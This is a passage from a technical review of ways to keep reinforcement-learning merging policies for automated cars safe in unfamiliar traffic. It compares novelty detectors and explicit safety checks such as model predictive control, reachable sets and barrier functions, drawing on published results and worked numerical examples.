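The threshold has to come from familiar data alone, since nobody has recordings of the novel traffic. Haider and colleagues held back five of their 50 recorded episodes and tried three thresholds based on the scores from those five: the mean, the highest, and 1.5 times the highest. The highest score worked best on three of their four tasks. The mean worked better on the fourth, which had much longer episodes, because a few peaks in the held-out scores made the highest score too high a threshold. They consider their thresholding only a first step.

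For a merging policy, five held-out episodes of 100 decisions would give 500 scores. If familiar scores are independent, the next one has a 1 in 501 chance of exceeding the highest of these, or about one false alarm for every five ordinary merges. More held-out merges would lower that rate, but they would also raise the threshold, so the detector would miss more of the unusual drivers.

### Results on simulated robots

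The tests used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot run, and moving two kinds of robot arm. Partway through each episode, the team changed the mass of the robot's parts, altered the policy's actions or pushed on part of the robot. For severe changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.93 for a nearest-neighbour detector given the same states and actions.

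PEDM did about as well as random guessing on changes of about 1%. Missing these changes did little harm in these tasks, because the policy's reward also fell by no more than 1%. It could do more harm in a merge, where a slightly later or weaker reaction from the driver behind can determine whether two cars collide.

The pole-balancing task most resembles the problem of a familiar scene with an unfamiliar driver. The policy corrected for even severe changes so well that the states stayed ordinary, and detectors that received states without actions scored at most 0.55. PEDM scored 0.96 because it compared each action with its immediate effect.

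In the same study, Haider and colleagues also tested disagreement, the signal that value ensembles rely on. They used the spread of their five networks' forecasts as the score, without checking the forecasts against what happened next. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on the pole task and from about 0.9 to 0.48 on one of the robot arms. They suspect that the networks often make similar wrong predictions with high confidence. These were dynamics models rather than value estimates, but the result directly supports comparing a forecast with the outcome instead of relying on disagreement among the networks.

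Traffic is harder to forecast than a robot arm because the next state depends on people's choices. Haider and colleagues limited their work to tasks with no hidden information, but other drivers' intentions are hidden. Suppose 90% of followers in training brake at 1 m/s² and 10% accelerate at 1.5 m/s². Over a tenth of a second, the average change in speed is −0.075 m/s, with a standard deviation of about 0.075 m/s. An accelerating follower gains 0.15 m/s, three standard deviations above the average, and one or two of the thousand samples will probably lie beyond that. The nearest sample is then very close, so the detector raises no alarm. That is reasonable if the policy learned to cope with such drivers. But the same bell curve also covers behavior that no driver in training showed, such as holding an exactly constant speed.

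The formula averages over features, which causes another problem in traffic. If the state describes eight surrounding vehicles, good forecasts for seven of them dilute a large error for the eighth. A separate score for each vehicle would probably suit merging better.

### The accelerating follower against sensor noise

Suppose the detector forecasts, at the moment of the merge, that the follower will brake at 1 m/s², but the follower accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead. The position error is the difference between the two gaps calculated earlier, which is 0.31 m after half a second and 1.25 m after one second. The speed error grows by 2.5 m/s every second.

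Whether a detector can pick up a 0.31 m error depends on the sensors. With the measurement noise in Kamran's experiments, 1 m for distance and 2 m/s for speed, the error is undetectable in a single reading. With a sensor accurate to 0.1 m, it would be three standard deviations and fairly easy to detect.

A detector can make even poor readings useful by adding them up, because random noise tends to cancel while the follower's deviation keeps the same sign and accumulates. The table uses Kamran's noise levels and ten readings a second. The threshold at each time shown is set so that 1% of ordinary followers would exceed it. The last column describes an ideal test, which gives more weight to readings where the expected deviation is large compared with the noise.

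| Time after the move | Position error | Chance of detection from the latest distance reading | Chance of detection from all distance and speed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.31 m | 2% | 9% |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 14% | 80% |
| 1.5 s | 2.81 m | 69% | over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the detector starts with the follower's exact position and speed, that errors in successive readings are independent, and that the test is designed for this particular deviation.

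They also leave out the variation among ordinary drivers. Suppose followers in training brake at 1 m/s² on average, and their accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A follower who accelerates at 1.5 m/s² is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one ordinary follower in 160 is at least that far above it. A detector that flags this driver will also raise false alarms for those ordinary followers, and more readings or better sensors won't prevent that.

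PEDM has a further difficulty here because it makes a new forecast at every step from the latest observation. This is sensible, since learned models lose accuracy over long forecasts, but it means the errors never build up. At ten steps a second, the follower's position differs from each forecast by just over 1 cm and its speed by 0.25 m/s. With noisy sensors, a detector would have to combine many of these small errors or forecast further ahead.

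### Averaging the errors in a driving simulator

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tried the first option in CARLA. Their policy controls a car that approaches an obstacle and chooses every 0.1 seconds whether to brake or accelerate. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and in familiar conditions its errors should average zero. The detector tests whether they still do by calculating

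τ = D̄ / (σ / √N)

where D̄ is the average of the last N errors and σ is their standard deviation. If every error is shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, no single one looks odd. After 10 steps τ is only 0.9, but after 50 it is 2.1, which is just significant at the 5% level.

Some moments are harder to predict than others, so a second network estimates how large the prediction error normally is in each state. The test then gives less weight to errors in states where they are usually large. Gardille and Ahmad found that this made the test more sensitive to subtle changes.

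They tested two changes, and the policy sometimes hit the obstacle under both. The first increased the car's acceleration by 10%, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.82. The second replaced clear midday weather with hard rain at sunset, which made the camera system overestimate the distance to the obstacle, and the AUROC was 0.93. However, the tests needed more than 50 samples, or 5 seconds of driving, to reach significance. In the running example, the ego vehicle would have used half its acceleration lane by then, and the accelerating follower would be about to hit it.

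Neither change in this driving experiment involved another driver. A follower who speeds up instead of braking departs much further from the forecast than an engine with 10% more acceleration, so it might take fewer samples to detect. The experiment is a short preliminary study and doesn't test this.

### Statistics of recent movement

There are other ways to detect a change in movement besides prediction error. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that single-step forecasts miss disturbances that persist over time. For example, a smudge on a camera lens shifts a whole series of readings in the same way but may barely affect any one transition.

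Their detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten observations together. For each variable in the state, it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. It splits the training data at random values until each point is alone, because unusual points tend to take fewer splits to separate. DEXTER uses one forest per variable and averages their scores.

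An extended version, DEXTER+C, accumulates the scores with a method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average score in familiar conditions. Suppose Ā is 0.50, a novel driver scores 0.56 at every step, and the alarm threshold for S is 0.5. No single score stands out, but S grows by 0.06 per step and passes the threshold on the ninth step. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar episodes trigger an alarm. For merging, a rate per episode is more useful than a rate per decision because it gives the share of ordinary merges that the detector would interrupt.

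The tests used artificial time series and standard control tasks, not driving. In the new tests, random noise was present throughout and changed only by becoming correlated over time. On the artificial series, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89, and PEDM had about 0.5. On the pole-balancing task with noisy observations, DEXTER scored 0.81 to 0.93 and PEDM 0.51 to 0.62.

For severe physical changes in the pole task, the ranking reversed. PEDM scored at least 0.90 and, with the same CUSUM rule, raised the alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER scored no more than 0.71 and took 50 steps or more. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. Detecting a driver who closes a gap might well require both, since the acceleration changes abruptly but the effect on position builds up slowly.

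DEXTER is also slow to compute. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace its 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the average over the window. The other measures how similar the latest value, x_w, is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σ (x_w − xᵢ)²

where s and σ are scaling constants. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and an average gain of about 5 percentage points in accuracy over strong baselines, again on standard reinforcement-learning tasks. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect the same few simple statistics.

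That may not hold for reactions in traffic. Suppose a follower starts at 25 m/s and its speed is read five times, a tenth of a second apart. By the last reading, braking at 1 m/s² takes it to 24.6 m/s, and accelerating at 1 m/s² takes it to 25.4 m/s. In both cases d is 0.30, so k is identical. The average speeds are 24.8 and 25.2 m/s, both normal on a motorway. The acceleration is unusual only because the ego vehicle has just moved in front, and a detector that scores each variable separately can't relate the acceleration to that move. DEXTER has the same limitation, and Nasvytis and colleagues list statistics that span several variables as future work.

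A designer could work around this by giving the detector a variable that already includes the connection, such as the difference between the follower's actual acceleration and the acceleration the IDM predicts for the same gap. But that difference is a prediction error, with the IDM's simple formula as the dynamics model.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

None of these thresholds has a performance guarantee. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. They classify a situation as OOD if the policy reaches a state that it rarely met in training or if the environment's transition function has changed.

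Their detector uses an ensemble of conditional variational autoencoders. Each network compresses the next state into a short code and then reconstructs it, with the current state as an extra input. The networks should reconstruct the next state accurately for transitions that were common in training and poorly for rare ones.

Calibration runs the trained policy for M transitions in the training environment. With N autoencoders, this gives M × N reconstruction errors, which the method sorts from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. With 1,000 transitions, five autoencoders and δ = 0.95, it would be the 4,750th of 5,000 errors. The detector flags a new transition only if all N of its errors reach the threshold.

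Prashant and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing a true-positive rate for OOD detection at a chosen confidence level, provided that there are enough calibration errors and they are representative of training. But the calibration data contain only familiar transitions, so the standard conformal argument limits the rate of false alarms. If new familiar transitions come from the same distribution as the calibration ones, at most about 5% of them will trigger an alarm. It doesn't guarantee what share of novel transitions the detector will catch, because that depends on how different they are. For example, an unfamiliar driver who behaves normally until the ego vehicle merges produces normal errors until then.

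The limit on false alarms is also weaker than it sounds, because 5% per decision allows an average of five false alarms in every ordinary merge. The rate is an average over all the calibration data. If merging made up 5% of the recorded driving and was the hardest part to predict, the detector could sound the alarm throughout every merge and stay within its limit. A developer would have to calibrate on merges alone, and perhaps separately for light and dense traffic. Once a fallback takes over, the car may enter states that the policy's own driving never produced, where the calibration no longer applies.

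On adapted reinforcement-learning benchmarks, the method improved detection by up to 17% over earlier detectors. Aljaafari and colleagues object that it requires training and calibrating generative models and depends heavily on how well those models reconstruct transitions.

The definition also differs from PEDM's because Prashant and colleagues want an alarm wherever the outcome is too random to predict, even if training contained plenty of similar cases. In mixed traffic where half of all followers yield and half accelerate, PEDM should accept either reaction, but this definition classes the situation as OOD. Such an alarm might be a useful warning of risk, but it would not show that drivers' behavior had changed.

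### Running the prediction backwards

A large prediction error may come from a novel driver or from a moment that is always hard to predict. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tries to separate the two by adding a second model. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the reverse model reconstructs the current state from the next state and the action. The detector subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, so if a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel.

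The following numbers are invented:

| Transition | Forward log-likelihood | Reverse log-likelihood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy to predict | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Familiar but hard to predict | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Novel | −5 | −2 | −3 |

The detector measures how many standard deviations the difference is from its normal value at that point in the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

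The reverse model added no measurable benefit. Mittag and colleagues built a control with the same calibration and averaging but only the forward model. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from the full detector's, but it did better on a second accuracy measure and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. They recommend using the forward-only version.

The study is still useful because it measures how much each part of a forward-prediction detector improves detection. At a medium level of disturbance, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040. Calibrating each time step separately added 0.009, and giving the models the action added about 0.010 across all levels. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small effect of the action to nearly deterministic policies, whose actions could mostly be predicted from the state. The same would apply to most merging policies.

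All six test environments were control tasks or a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For merging, calibrating by distance from the end of the lane might take the place of calibrating by time step, because other drivers may become harder to predict as the ego vehicle runs out of room.

### Detectors built for traffic

Traffic researchers also use prediction errors to find rare, dangerous scenes for testing automated vehicles. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) does this by learning a model of normal driving and treating departures from its predictions as anomalies. It argues against simple rules, such as a threshold on time to collision, because they consider only two vehicles at a time and give false alarms in complex traffic. The same argument applies to a merge, where the follower's behaviour depends on both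 the ego vehicle and the car ahead.

*REDOUBT*, a system that Wang, Zhou and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, checks both the inputs and the outputs of a motion planner. They tested it on the nuPlan scenes with four planners that had learned from recorded human driving.

The input check estimates how common a scene is in the planner's training data, using the planner's internal encoding of the scene. It relies on flow matching, which learns a gradual transformation from a simple probability distribution to the distribution of familiar scenes. Running the transformation backwards gives a probability density for any new scene, and a low density suggests the scene is unfamiliar. The output check is a network that estimates whether the planned path will lead to an at-fault collision or take the car off the road. Both scores also use the probabilities that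 the planner gives to its candidate paths.

REDOUBT treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the planned path looks safe. Wang and colleagues use two examples to show why one check isn't enough. A dense left turn was a familiar type of scene, but the planned path led to a collision. In an unprotected turn across traffic, which training had not included, the planner's confidence was still high.

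In simulations where other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle, the input check had an average AUROC of 0.82, a clear improvement over the best alternative's 0.76. But with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar scenes passed, it caught only about 39% of unfamiliar ones. To identify 95% of at-fault collisions, the output check also had to flag 58% of the cases without one.

The two checks together flagged 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations. Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. The percentage also doesn't account for false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%.

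For merging, the test's definition of "unfamiliar" is a bigger limitation. Wang and colleagues ranked nuPlan's 73 scenario types by frequency and treated the rarer half, about 5% of the data, as OOD. The test therefore measures whether REDOUBT detects rare types of scene, not whether it detects an unusual driver in an ordinary one. The planners already predict the paths of surrounding vehicles, so a developer could add a check that compares those predictions with the paths the vehicles take.

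A designer can also write down what normal traffic looks like instead of having a model learn it. Software from the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) *Scenario-based Monitoring* project compares a moving vehicle's behaviour with a formal description of a scenario, derived from diagrams called Traffic Sequence Charts. The monitor can trigger a safety manoeuvre when behaviour matches an unsafe pattern, or hand over control to a human when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

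A chart for merging might require that the follower be no faster one second after the merge than at the start. This would identify the accelerating follower without training data, and an engineer could see which rule the driver had broken. But it would also flag a follower who sped up slightly and left plenty of room, unless the chart allowed for that.

### Familiar drivers in unfamiliar proportions

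Traffic can change without any single transition being unusual. Suppose 10% of followers in training refused to make room, and in a new city 60% do. Each refusal resembles ones from training, so a good dynamics model includes it among its predicted outcomes and PEDM raises no alarm. But the policy learned to merge in traffic where 90% of followers made room.

This change becomes visible over several merges. In the training traffic, six or more refusals would occur in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten merges. A detector that counts refusals could pick up the new proportions fairly quickly, even though no single driver would be unusual enough to flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that monitors in general have to work over different time-frames, since some changes are sudden and others slow. The advantage of the slower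 monitor in merging is that it can give a warning before the next merge begins, although the car has to get through the earlier ones first.

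## The case for checking every manoeuvre, familiar or not

Novelty is an unreliable sign of danger. Lubars and colleagues found that each of their merging policies crashed occasionally even in the traffic it had trained on, where a perfect novelty detector would raise no alarm. Conversely, a main road emptier than any in training is novel but harmless. Some researchers therefore ignore novelty and build systems that check, before each manoeuvre, whether it is safe under explicit assumptions about the other drivers.

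Such a check needs a set D of things that the surrounding drivers might do, and a horizon H, which is how far into the future it predicts. It approves a manoeuvre u if

gap(t, u, d) ≥ g_min for every d in D and every t from 0 to H

and if the car can still continue safely from wherever it is at time H. The training traffic does not appear in this condition. If D includes followers who accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the check allows for one who accelerates at 1.5 m/s², even if no driver in training ever did so. It also does this before the ego vehicle changes lane.

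A safety filter is a component that runs this check and replaces unsafe actions. The replacement often comes from model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short trajectory under explicit constraints, carries out the first step and then plans again.

### A trajectory solver that supervises the policy

Lubars and colleagues combined their policies with a solver that plans on a graph of time against distance along the ego vehicle's path. A main-road car blocks part of this graph from the moment it enters the path. The solver divides the next 5 seconds into 0.3-second steps and the distance into 5 cm steps, then searches for the curve with the lowest penalty that avoids the blocked parts. The penalty rises with acceleration, jerk, closeness to other cars and departure from a desired speed.

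On its own, the solver never crashed in these tests, but it was slow and rough. In the densest traffic it took 29.8 seconds per merge, against 25.0 for the policy trained there, and its mean jerk was three times as high. It predicts the other cars as if the ego vehicle were following its lane, so it can't plan on a driver braking to let it in, which the policy learned from experience that drivers do.

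The combined controller decides at every step which of the two should drive:

1. It predicts the policy's trajectory by feeding the policy one predicted state after another.
2. If this trajectory brings the car within 10 cm of another vehicle, the solver drives.
3. If the solver can't find a safe way to continue from the end of the trajectory, the solver drives.
4. If the policy would stand still while the solver would make progress, or would cover less distance with more jerk, the solver drives. Otherwise the policy does.

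The third step is needed because a trajectory can be free of collisions and still end where braking can no longer prevent one, such as 6 m behind a car that is 10 m/s slower. At 6 m/s², the braking limit in these tests, matching that car's speed requires a gap of more than 8 m.

In the traffic each policy had trained on, the combination had no crashes in 4,000 merges and was faster and smoother than the solver alone. The next table gives its results in novel traffic.

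| Change from the training traffic | Crash rate, combined | Time to merge, combined | Time to merge, solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, smaller gaps | 0.175% | 24.7 s | 29.8 s |
| Same speed, larger gaps | 0.05% | 22.8 s | 25.7 s |
| Slower traffic | 0% | 24.4 s | 29.8 s |
| Faster traffic | 0% | 15.5 s | 14.5 s |

This is a very large improvement, since the policy in the third row crashed in most of its merges when it drove alone. But there were still seven crashes in the first row and two in the second, in conditions where the solver alone had none. The prediction in step 3 was probably slightly wrong at times, which let the policy take the car to a position where the solver could no longer prevent a crash.

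Lubars and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is a larger minimum distance, which would make the solver take over sooner. The other, which is close to a novelty detector, is a controller that detects the type of traffic around it and switches to the solver alone when the combination can't guarantee safety there.

The solver's own perfect record also needs some qualification, because the team chose its settings from hundreds of candidates partly because the solver merged successfully every time with them. The controller also had access to the exact position, speed and acceleration of every car within 125 m, and the simulated drivers braked to avoid hitting the ego vehicle.

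### Choosing among manoeuvres that are already safe

Another arrangement prevents the policy from proposing anything unsafe. In *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021), an MPC planner produces every trajectory, and the learned policy only influences which kind.

The planner treats the place where the two roads meet as a conflict zone and plans for the worst case. It assumes that the closest car approaching the zone accelerates at 4 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s, and that the closest car beyond the zone brakes at 4 m/s² to a standstill. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner looks for a trajectory that clears the zone at least half a second before the approaching car could arrive and still lets the ego vehicle stop half a metre behind the car ahead. If it finds one, the ego vehicle goes. Otherwise, the ego vehicle gives way by following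 a trajectory that lets it stop before the zone.

The policy, a deep Q-network, chooses how to give way. It can keep its speed up and brake late, slow gently from the start, or hold a steady speed until the other driver's intention is clearer. All three options satisfy the same stopping constraint.

This leaves room for cooperation despite the worst-case assumptions. A car 30 m from the zone at 10 m/s could arrive in 2.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle would have to clear the zone within 1.7 seconds. If the other driver has slowed to 2 m/s at the same distance, the car could arrive in 3.4 seconds at the earliest, which gives the ego vehicle 2.9 seconds. The planner doesn't need to assume that the driver is yielding, because a car that has slowed down can't arrive as soon.

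Kamran and colleagues report no collisions in their simulated evaluations. With other cars averaging 15 m/s and 70% of drivers cooperative, the learned policy needed 9.7 seconds, compared with 11.7 for a planner that always gave way in the same neutral manner. The policy's discomfort score, based on jerk above 5 m/s³, was half the planner's. With only 30% of drivers cooperative, the policy needed 13.2 seconds and the planner 14.1.

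A version that chose among the three options at random is more informative about novel traffic, because it stands in for a policy whose training is useless. It was fast but very uncomfortable. Its discomfort score was about 20, compared with 1.1 for the learned policy, but Kamran and colleagues describe it as equally safe. In this design, a policy that misreads unfamiliar drivers should therefore make the drive less comfortable or slower rather than cause a crash.

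That holds only while the drivers stay within the planner's assumptions, and the simulator may already have violated one of them. It draws desired speeds from normal distributions, one with a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Unless something caps these speeds, half the drivers from that distribution have desired speeds above the planner's assumed maximum. The half-second margin may have compensated for the difference, and so may the simulated cars' acceleration limit of 2 m/s².

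### Every position another car could reach

Reachable sets extend the worst-case idea to all the surrounding vehicles at every moment. A vehicle's reachable set contains every position it could occupy at a given time. For a main-road car at position s₀ with speed v, maximum acceleration a and maximum braking b, the position after t seconds satisfies

s₀ + vt − ½bt² ≤ s(t) ≤ s₀ + vt + ½at²

until it stops or reaches a speed limit. The filter adds the length of the car and obtains a stretch of road that may be occupied. It repeats this for each vehicle and each moment, then compares the result with the trajectory that the policy's action would produce. It approves the action only if the trajectory stays clear and ends where the car could still carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as stopping on the ramp. If the action fails the test, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it verified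 one step earlier.

This guarantee holds whatever other drivers intend, as long as they stay within the assumed limits, but the sets grow quickly. In the running example, two main-road cars travel at 25 m/s with a 20 m gap between them. If either may accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², the stretch of road between them that is guaranteed to stay free after t seconds is 20 − 4t² metres long. That is 16 m after one second and 4 m after two, which is too short for a 5 m car. Even with speeds capped at 35 m/s, the gap would have to start at about 92 m, or 3.7 seconds, to guarantee room for five seconds. The cars in the example are 0.8 seconds apart, so the ego vehicle would reach the end of the ramp without permission to merge.

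Kamran and colleagues criticise this approach for ignoring interaction. A car that only avoids occupied areas does not respond to a driver who is making room or edge forward to find out whether one will. Their planner uses similar worst-case limits but learns how to approach the gap.

A filter can be less strict if it limits how fast the car may approach danger instead of ruling out every possible collision. Kong and colleagues do this with a barrier function. If m is the distance left before two vehicles touch, the next action must satisfy

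m(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · m(now)

With λ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, a car with 5 m to spare may close in at 5 m/s at most, and a car with 1 m to spare at 1 m/s. With λ = 0.9, the limits are nine times as high. When the policy's action would break the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't. Each row of the table covers 10,000 simulated on-ramp merges.

| Filter setting | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful merges |
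|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11.03% | 2.32% | 86.65% |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.87% | 4.71% | 94.42% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.47% | 4.95% | 94.58% |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.28% | 5.93% | 93.79% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.11% | 7.07% | 92.82% |

Even the loosest setting prevents most of the collisions. Tightening the filter from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.1 avoids a further 36 collisions per 10,000 merges but adds 212 timeouts, about six for each collision avoided. The study doesn't report a change in the traffic between training and testing, so these figures show the tradeoff between collisions and timeouts, not how well the filter works with novel drivers.

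### Rehearsing the merge with altered drivers

A check can also include the policy's own reactions. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, simulate the policy in altered copies of the current scene before letting it drive. In each copy, one nearby vehicle ignores everything around it and either brakes at 2 m/s², holds its speed or accelerates at 2 m/s². Four neighbours therefore require 12 copies. Each simulation lasts one second, with the policy controlling the ego vehicle.

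The method then averages the collision rate over all the copies, and a conventional driving model takes over if the average exceeds a set limit. Averaging can hide a dangerous case if the limit is too high. One collision in 12 copies gives a rate of 8.3%, so a limit of 10% would allow a merge that is certain to fail if the driver behind accelerates. A limit of zero would allow a merge only if none of the copies had a collision.

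Hart and Knoll see this partly as a test of competence. A policy that handles all the altered scenes either was trained on similar ones or generalises to them, and the difference doesn't matter for driving. Hart and Knoll also measure how far the ego vehicle's path shifts when a neighbour's behaviour changes. If the car ahead brakes hard and the path stays the same, the policy has probably not learned to respond to that car.

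After training, the paper's merging policy merged successfully only 32% of the time and collided 48% of the time. With the check in place and a limit of zero, the policy drove 76% of the time, the car reached its goal in 99.8% of cases, and there were no collisions in 250 episodes. That is too few episodes to rule out a true collision rate of about 1%. It is also unclear how much of the success belongs to the policy, because the paper describes the fallback in some places as a lane-following model and in another as MOBIL, a rule-based lane-changing model that might have completed some merges itself.

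A one-second simulation can miss a collision on a motorway. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle merges 5 m ahead of a follower who is 3 m/s faster, which ends in a collision if the driver has a normal human reaction time. Even if the follower accelerates at 2 m/s², it closes only 4 m in the first second, so the simulation ends without a collision and the manoeuvre passes the check. The check runs again at later steps and may then reject the policy, but by then the ego vehicle is already in the lane, and a fallback that responds only to the car in front won't help with the one behind.

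Altering one vehicle at a time also misses combinations, such as a leader who brakes while the follower accelerates. Covering every combination for four neighbours with three behaviours each would require 81 copies. Hart and Knoll mention replacing several drivers at once as future work.

### A shield that hardly changed the collision rate

The on-ramp study by Li and colleagues illustrates why a low collision rate doesn't show that a check is working. When their policy picks one of its five manoeuvres, an MPC module predicts where the ego vehicle would be a few steps later, and the check compares this with where neighbouring vehicles would be at constant speed. If moving left would lead to a collision, the car slows down instead. It also slows down if accelerating or holding speed would keep it level with a car in the target lane, because it would then run out of road.

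The team trained the policy in medium traffic and tested it in 400 episodes at each of three densities. It succeeded in 99.0% to 99.5% of episodes and collided in 0.3% to 0.5%. But a version without the shield had the same collision rates at all three densities. That version had learned under a limit on accumulated risk, which may have been enough to keep collisions rare. The shield and a change to the learning method together raised the success rate by about two percentage points in medium and dense traffic, and the policy took fewer risky actions.

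With only one or two collisions per 400 episodes, the test couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. It also changed only the density of the traffic, which consisted entirely of IDM vehicles. Li and colleagues prove that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected cost, but the proof assumes that the replacement leads to safer states from then on. That assumption may not hold when a driver behaves unexpectedly. The controller that carries out the manoeuvre currently has no collision constraints, and they suggest adding some.

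### From an intersection to a motorway

Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic result in favour of MPC in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*. They trained two systems at simulated intersections without traffic lights, then tested them on a highway merge without further training. One was a PPO policy that controlled the car directly. In the other, a PPO policy chose only a target speed, and MPC computed the acceleration and steering. A third system used MPC with no learning. Each system drove 1,000 merges at each of three traffic levels.

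| System | Success with 1 or 2 other vehicles | Success with 4 other vehicles | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0% | 0% | Left the road every time |
| MPC with a learned target speed | 100% | 83.3% | Collisions |
| MPC alone | 100% | 87.8% | Collisions |

This test changes the road as well as the traffic. The plain policy left the road within the first few simulation steps, before the other drivers could have mattered much, because it steered for the wrong layout. The MPC systems follow a predefined reference path, so they didn't have to infer the shape of the new road from training. The comparison shows that MPC can keep a car on an unfamiliar road, but it provides almost no evidence about how MPC handles unfamiliar drivers.

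The comparison between the two MPC systems is more relevant. At the intersections, the learned target speed reduced the collision rate from 23.1% to 18.2%. In the hardest merges it raised the rate from 12.2% to 16.7%, a statistically significant reversal. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to learned speed patterns that suited crossing traffic but interfered with finding a gap. The MPC layer kept the policy's poor target speeds from taking the car off the road, but it did not keep them from causing crashes.

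Part of the reason is that this system has no constraint that forbids a collision. It assumes that other vehicles will hold a constant speed, and if it predicts a conflict too soon, it steadily lowers the target speed to zero. The optimiser then weighs that target against other goals. A fair test of strict checking would need the worst-case constraints that Kamran and colleagues used.

### The drivers that each check assumes

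All these systems depend on what they assume about other people, and the assumptions differ widely.

| System | Assumed behaviour of other drivers | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lubars and colleagues | Follow a simple driver model | The solver drives |
| Kamran and colleagues | Accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s² | The car plans to stop before the conflict zone |
| Hart and Knoll | One at a time, brake or accelerate at 2 m/s² or hold speed | A conventional driving model takes over |
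| Li and colleagues | Hold speed | Usually, the car slows down |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Hold speed | The target speed falls to zero |

The most convenient assumption is that other vehicles hold a constant speed, but it is also the easiest to violate. In the running example, a follower who stays at the same speed never closes the 7.5 m gap behind the ego vehicle, so the check approves the merge. A follower who accelerates at 1.5 m/s² closes it in 3.2 seconds. The check then fails as a learned policy does, because a driver behaves unexpectedly, but the mistaken expectation comes from the check's prediction instead of the training traffic.

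The fallback can make the conflict worse. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², the accelerating follower reaches it in 1.8 seconds instead of 3.2. Slowing down is a sensible default on the ramp, but once the vehicle is in the lane, it helps only when the danger is ahead.

Stricter assumptions avoid this but, as already calculated for reachable sets, a strict enough check approves no gap in dense traffic. Relaxing the assumed acceleration limit from 4 m/s² to 1 m/s² makes gaps available again, but the check then doesn't account for a driver who accelerates at 2 m/s². No setting removes both problems, because merging in dense traffic depends on other drivers making room, and they could choose not to.

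Some kinds of behaviour may be missing from the list. Hart and Knoll mention that other vehicles might suddenly change lanes, but their altered drivers only change speed. On a motorway with several lanes, a car from the far side could move into the gap the ego vehicle is aiming for. A check that considers only cars already in the target lane would not allow for this, even if it used worst-case accelerations for those cars.

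Apart from Kamran and colleagues' evaluation, which varies the share of cooperative drivers, these studies barely test unfamiliar reactions. The case that explicit checks handle such drivers is mainly the logical one that a check works if the drivers stay within its assumptions and its model of the car is accurate. No one can claim as much for a policy alone, but it is far from certain that both conditions will hold.

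### How defenders of checking reply

Defenders of checking every manoeuvre can point out that all approaches make assumptions about drivers, and that a learned policy's assumptions are spread across thousands of network weights, where nobody can inspect them. An engineer can read an explicit assumption such as "up to 4 m/s²", compare it with measured traffic and change it. Kong and colleagues' results show that changing a single setting directly shifts the balance between collisions and delays.

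Checking often also makes moderate assumptions safer than they look. If the follower accelerates at 1.5 m/s², a constant-speed prediction is off by less than 1 cm after a tenth of a second, and the next check starts from the follower's new position and speed. While the ego vehicle is still on the ramp, it can abandon the merge at any check if it has kept enough distance to stop. This argument is weaker once the car has crossed into the lane, so the check on the decision to cross needs a long horizon. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Rahmani and colleagues' combined system took an average of 38 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.7 for the plain policy, and the limit was 100.

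Kamran and colleagues' design is the best answer so far to the charge of excessive caution. The worst case depends on the current speeds and distances, so it becomes less restrictive as a driver makes room, and a policy can learn to approach in a way that encourages this. However, the drivers in that study yielded by slowing almost to a stop near the conflict zone, which opens a very large gap. A motorway driver might make room by slowing only 2 m/s, which would barely change the worst case. The fail-safe also works less well at motorway speed, because a car that has stopped at the end of a ramp needs more than 8 seconds and about 104 m to get back to 25 m/s at 3 m/s², and it no longer has that distance.

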